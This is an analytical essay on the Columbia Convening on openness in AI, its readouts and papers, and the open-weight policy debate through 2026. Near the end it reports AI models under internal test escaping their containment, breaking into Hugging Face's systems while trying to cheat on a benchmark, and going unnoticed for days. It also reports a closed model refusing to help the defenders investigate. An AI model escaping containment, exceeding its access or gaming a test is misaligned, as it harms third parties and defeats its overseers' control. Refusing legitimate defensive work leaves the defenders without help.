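The AI Now Institute sent its executive director, Amba Kak, and managing director, Sarah Myers West. The institute has argued that openness can entrench large companies. One reason is that adapting and running a large model takes expensive hardware, so free weights do not necessarily weaken the companies that own that hardware, as Basdevant and colleagues note. Builders who rely on a company's free model also depend on that company's future decisions. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) points out that a company like Meta can stop releasing models or tighten its licenses at any time.

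Kak signed the joint statement, so AI Now was not against openness. But it did not see publishing a model as a substitute for regulation, since in August 2023 it had joined Accountable Tech and EPIC in proposing that outside auditors check foundation models before release, with full access to the data.

Yann LeCun was more optimistic about what openness could do to the market. When Meta released its first LLaMA model, he said that "the platform that will win will be the open one", as Brammer recounts. According to Wai Chee Dimock's Scientific American article *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call*, LeCun also maintained that OpenAI had nothing to be secretive about because half a dozen startups had already developed the technology behind ChatGPT. Together with his charge that rival companies wanted regulation to protect themselves, this implies that secrecy and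 rules keep the market closed more than superior knowledge does.

LeCun and AI Now in effect disagreed about what newcomers lack, and Biderman's Senate statement contains evidence for both views. EleutherAI, founded by independent researchers, had three times released what was then the largest open source language model in the world, which suggests that the knowledge to build one was available. But that knowledge was evidently not enough, since no American university had trained a language model with 20 billion parameters or more, and Biderman asked Congress to pay for more computing power.

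Merouane Debbah, who had developed NOOR, the first large language model in Arabic, stressed the importance of AI that does not follow rigid Western benchmarks. He was speaking on Computer Says Maybe, a podcast hosted by the convening's facilitator, Alix Dunn. This was less contentious, and Basdevant and colleagues list greater cultural diversity in foundation models among the points of agreement.

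### The charge of commercial interest

Meta and IBM, both on the list, had launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with over 50 other founding members. Annunziata's title at IBM included the Alliance. Dimock thought the Alliance's goals were important but accused both companies of not being open about their own practices. Within a day of the launch, Meta announced an image generator trained on 1.1 billion photos from Facebook and Instagram. Dimock also noted that a draft of the EU's AI Act would exempt some open source models from strict rules, which gave companies another reason to promote openness. Atkinson (2025) criticizes developers more broadly for talking about "democratization" and "innovation" to win exemptions that closed systems do not get.

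Meta partly conceded the point. Joelle Pineau, its vice president for AI research, told The Verge that the limits in Llama 2's license were needed to balance the benefits of sharing information against the possible cost to Meta's business. She added that even limited openness had helped Meta's researchers focus their work, according to *Meta generative ai models open source* (2023). The Open Source Initiative objected to Meta calling the result open source, not to Meta protecting itself from competitors. In a later post, *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, it accused the company of trying to redefine the term for its own benefit.

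The closest thing to a reply from IBM is the Alliance's stated aim of "open, safe, responsible AI", with shared standards and benchmarks to reduce harm. A better defense is IBM's later conduct, since in 2025 the Open Source Initiative named its Granite models among those whose developers were releasing more of their training code.

Dimock conceded that Meta and IBM might be right to distance themselves from more secretive rivals. Meta's commercial motive helps explain the limits of its openness, since the main restrictions in Llama 2's license protected the company from potential rivals.

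### How far the group could speak for others

The group was well qualified to discuss the meaning of "open". It included the head of the body that maintains the open source definition, the author of the best-known scale for how openly AI models are released, and people from several organizations that had released their own models. They disagreed about licenses, training data and the motives of large companies, and some had publicly criticized other participants.

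The group was much less representative on whether developers should publish the most capable models at all. Mozilla's announcement describes the attendees as having "very divergent views and motivations for openness", but everyone it describes favors some form of openness. Some wanted staged release, and others wanted every part of a system to be as open as possible. Brammer could present the risks, but no developer that kept its best models closed was there to defend that choice, nor were the researchers who had argued most fully for withholding weights. Consensus among these 44 people is therefore weak evidence of what the wider field would accept.

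The list was also mostly North American. Biderman had told the Senate that, of the world's five largest publicly released language models, only the smallest came from the United States, and the others came from the United Arab Emirates, France, China and Russia. Debbah's institute is in Abu Dhabi and Hugging Face is a French-American company, but nobody on the list had a Chinese or Russian affiliation. Any definition this group agreed on would still have needed the support of developers who had no part in writing it. More than two years later, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) found that the boundary between open source and open-weight AI "remains unsettled" and that leading developers were still writing their own licenses.

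## What the group published and how it continued to 2026

Mozilla released the first results, Marda's technical readout and Tiwari's policy readout, on March 27, 2024, four weeks after the meeting. According to Mozilla's accompanying post, *Readouts from the Columbia Convening on openness and AI*, Marda wrote for people who build AI systems, while Tiwari wrote for policymakers, to explain "how and why" they should support openness.

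### The two readouts

Marda's readout lists unfinished work. According to Mozilla, participants wanted a guide to which parts of a system a developer should open, and how far, for a given goal such as reproducible research. They also pointed out that a developer may withhold data because it is expensive or legally sensitive, rather than out of a preference for secrecy. They wanted the framework to still fit the next generation of AI systems.

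Tiwari's readout lists ten benefits of openness, including lower costs for public bodies, less wasteful training and better tools for regulators. Some of these benefits require more than openness. For example, Tiwari writes that openness gives people recourse when an automated decision harms them. Published code or data might help a rejected loan applicant show that the decision was wrong, but the applicant would still need a legal right to have it changed.

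The readout is more balanced when it turns to the six parts of the AI stack, where Tiwari sets drawbacks beside the benefits:

| Part | A benefit of opening it | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Outsiders can assess quality and fairness | It may expose intellectual property |
| Datasets | Researchers can look for bias | Personal information may leak |
| Model weights | Outsiders can test the model and adapt it to other languages | Someone may alter or exploit the model |
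| Documentation | Users can compare models fairly | It may create false trust in a system's safety |
| Distribution terms | Staged release allows scrutiny at each step | Strict terms may deter safety research |
| Guardrails | Outsiders can test safety techniques | Attackers may learn how to get around them |

The row on weights leaves out the argument that had started the 2023 dispute, which is that nobody can recall weights after release.

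Four of Tiwari's thirteen recommendations to governments are about encouraging openness, five are about managing risks and four are about industrial policy. They include antitrust rules adapted to AI, independent audits that would eventually become binding, and liability rules that separate the duties of a model's developers from those of its deployers. Tiwari also recommends public investment in computing power that avoids strengthening the dominant cloud companies. None of the thirteen covers whether governments should restrict the weights of the most capable models.

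### The Commerce Department's consultation

That omission matters because March 27 was also the deadline for comments in the US Commerce Department's consultation on those weights. Mozilla drew on the convening in its submission, and other respondents also cited the meeting, but the readouts contained no agreed answer to the department's main question.

In July 2024 the department's telecommunications agency advised the government to monitor the risks of open-weight models but not to restrict the models for now. Mozilla had asked for this, but so had many other respondents. The agency also assessed marginal risk, using the approach that Kapoor and colleagues had published two days before the convening, so any influence their paper had on the agency did not depend on the meeting.

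### The May 2024 paper

Mozilla had promised a longer document "in the coming weeks", and it released one on May 21. The paper's 16 authors had all attended the convening, and at least five had a tie to Mozilla. The acknowledgments name five more attendees who gave input: Amba Kak, Irene Solaiman, Stella Biderman, Aviya Skowron and Martin Tisné. The other 23 people on the 44-person attendance list appear only in a general note of thanks.

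Basdevant and colleagues propose describing openness part by part. A developer might publish a model's weights, keep the training data secret and document the evaluations only briefly, and a single word like "open" doesn't show these differences. They also distinguish the model from the system built around it, which includes the hardware, the user interface and the safeguards. They wanted to give others a common description from which to build definitions and rules, and they set no required level of openness.

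An appendix shows how this could work, using the Model Openness Framework, a ranking the Linux Foundation published in March 2024. The framework sorts models into three classes: the lowest requires only what people need to use the model, the middle one adds tooling, and the highest requires every component under an open license. Basdevant and colleagues map its 17 items onto their own diagram and call the framework a "normative layer", meaning a set of requirements added to a description. They present the Open Source Initiative's draft definition as another such approach.

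Yann LeCun of Meta and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative are both authors, although Maffulli's organization had accused Meta of misusing the term "open source". Because the paper set no requirements, both could accept a description of Llama 2 as a model with public weights and a restrictive license without agreeing on what to call it.

Mozilla was less neutral when it released the paper. In its post, it cited an estimate that open source software is worth over $8 trillion and noted that export controls on encryption in early web browsers proved counterproductive.

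### What the paper left open

A second appendix sets out questions the authors did not settle. Several are about release, including whether developers should share models in stages, whether outsiders should assess a model before it goes on the market, and whether anyone should publish the most advanced models at all. Basdevant and colleagues report the view that publication involves unacceptable trade-offs, but neither accept nor rebut it.

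Training data was another point of disagreement. The paper reports broad agreement that an open source model needs public code, weights and architecture. Some developers think it needs public training data too. They compare training to compiling, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, and consider the dataset part of the source an engineer would need to rebuild the model. Others reply that people can retrain or fine-tune a model without the original data. Both points are true, because the second is about adapting an existing model rather than rebuilding it.

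The paper also records a disagreement over whether developers should train refusals into a model before releasing its weights. Some see little point, since a malicious user can undo the training. Others object that no single set of values is correct and people need models reflecting different cultures. A third group says the training protects against accidental harm and was never going to stop a deliberate attacker. The third position seems the most useful, since most users will never try to remove a safeguard, but it means something else has to stop those who do.

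The paper closes with a hope that future work would add more about safety measures, and the organizers' next meeting took up that subject.

### The second convening and ROOST

Mozilla and Columbia held the second Columbia Convening in San Francisco on November 19, 2024. (Columbia IGP's 2026 history wrongly places it in "the following year".) They asked whether openness could improve AI safety. According to IGP, the hope was for safety work that would be more decentralized, transparent and varied in language and culture. The working group of twelve prepared the program, and more than 45 people took part.

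François, Péran and colleagues published the proceedings in 2025, including a research agenda, a map of the tools available for deploying open models safely, and a survey of content filters, which screen what goes into a model or comes out of it. They concluded that openness can help safety by letting more people examine models and build defenses. They also found serious gaps: few safety tests in languages other than English, and weak defenses against attacks on AI agents, systems that act on their own through other software. They made safeguards for agents one of five research priorities, a little over a year before agents caused the breach that revived the debate.

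About 10 of the proceedings' 20 authors had attended the first convening, including François, Bdeir, Kapoor, Klyman and Marda, so IGP's statement that the meeting "reunited the group" is only partly right. The rest were new, which suggests that a core of organizers and researchers brought in different people as the subject changed.

François's nonprofit ROOST launched in February 2025, three months after the San Francisco meeting. It builds free tools for detecting and handling harmful content online, so its work overlaps with the survey of content filters. IGP and Mozilla don't mention ROOST in their 2026 accounts of the series, and François had worked in online safety for years before either meeting, so ROOST is better described as related work by one of the organizers than as a product of the convenings.

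### The 2026 article

The framework reached a wider technical audience in 2026, when Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a large computing society, published an article based on it. The article was out by August 20, when a Mozilla post by Surman described its publication as recent. François is the first author, as Basdevant was in 2024. The other authors include Surman, LeCun, and people from the Open Source Initiative, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Current AI, where Bdeir now works.

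The framework seems to have changed little. In *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, François again surveys earlier definitions, describes openness component by component, and declines to give "a definitive list of requirements". The new title uses the contested term "open source", whereas the 2024 paper was about "openness".

Surman writes in his post that the article treats openness "as a gradient rather than a binary", which makes it sound as if the group had rejected Maffulli's view that a system either is open source or is not. François and the other authors were more careful, writing that their framework enables normative definitions. The Open Source Initiative can therefore accept the framework's description of openness and still set its own definition of open source.

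Surman and IGP both stress that nobody can judge safety from the model alone, because the risk also depends on the safeguards and the setting in which people use it. The 2024 paper had already distinguished between model and system, and by August 2026 there was an example of why that distinction mattered.

### The breach of Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The system had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious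 intent.

The models were undergoing internal tests. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that they escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face through a previously unknown software flaw, and that OpenAI's staff did not know for several days. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) adds that the models were trying to cheat on a benchmark.

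Hugging Face's response to the intrusion gave supporters of open models an argument. A closed model refused to help with the investigation, so the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model. The strength of that argument depends on which account is right. Perrigo writes that Hugging Face could detect the intrusion only with the open model, while IGP says the model helped to analyze and contain it. In either case, the closed model's restrictions on cybersecurity requests prevented it from helping the defenders. Its developer could have fixed that by giving vetted defenders fuller access, without publishing any weights.

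Opponents instead concluded that releasing model weights would let many more people carry out a similar attack, although this one had happened without any release. Perrigo estimated that open models were three to six months behind the closed models that had carried out the attack, so anyone might soon be able to download something as capable.

### The open letter

On July 24 a group of technology companies published an open letter defending open-weight models. Mozilla was one of the 25 original signatories of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). So were Hugging Face, IBM, the Linux Foundation and Meta, which had all sent people to the February 2024 convening. By August 3, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but not the Open Source Initiative or the AI Now Institute.

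The letter's signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of them after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Seger and colleagues made that case in 2023, but Mozilla's joint statement that year did not address it. The signatories answer that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability.

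IGP used the letter to introduce the new article, but misread it in two places. It describes the letter as a response to the breach, which the letter never mentions. A Fortune (2026) headline linked the letter to Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model. Perrigo does see the breach as the background, and the companies may well have had both in mind. IGP also quotes the letter's call for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" as if it concerned limits on open models. That sentence is about companies that unlawfully extract value from closed models, and about protecting distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. IGP's post calls for precise definitions, but it wrongly describes training data as "the code used to train and operate systems".

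In a post the following month, Surman used the article to argue more generally that policymakers should stop treating open source AI as one thing. He did not mention the breach.

The article fits part of what happened in July. OpenAI's models were closed, but the environment meant to contain them failed, so a judgment based only on whether the weights were public would have missed the danger. The article is less useful for the decision governments faced. Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, proposed that governments test every model above a certain capability level before release, whether open or closed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had never wanted a ban on open weights. The 2024 paper had listed whether to assess models before release among its unanswered questions.

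### Use outside the group

Most of the published praise for the framework comes from people who helped to make it. The Open Source Initiative called the 2024 proceedings "a welcome addition" to its own work on a definition, but the Initiative's director was an author of the proceedings. Mozilla and IGP are the convening's hosts. *When Openness Fails* (2025), a paper by researchers outside the group, applies ideas from system safety to the assessment of openness. It cites the proceedings alongside the Initiative's definition and the Model Openness Framework. The citation shows that other researchers found the proceedings, but not that the proceedings changed what developers or governments did.

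Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington "debated a ban and declined it" during the summer. Mozilla took part in that debate by signing the letter, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 260 others, most of which had no connection to the convening.

Developers' practices have changed less. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.
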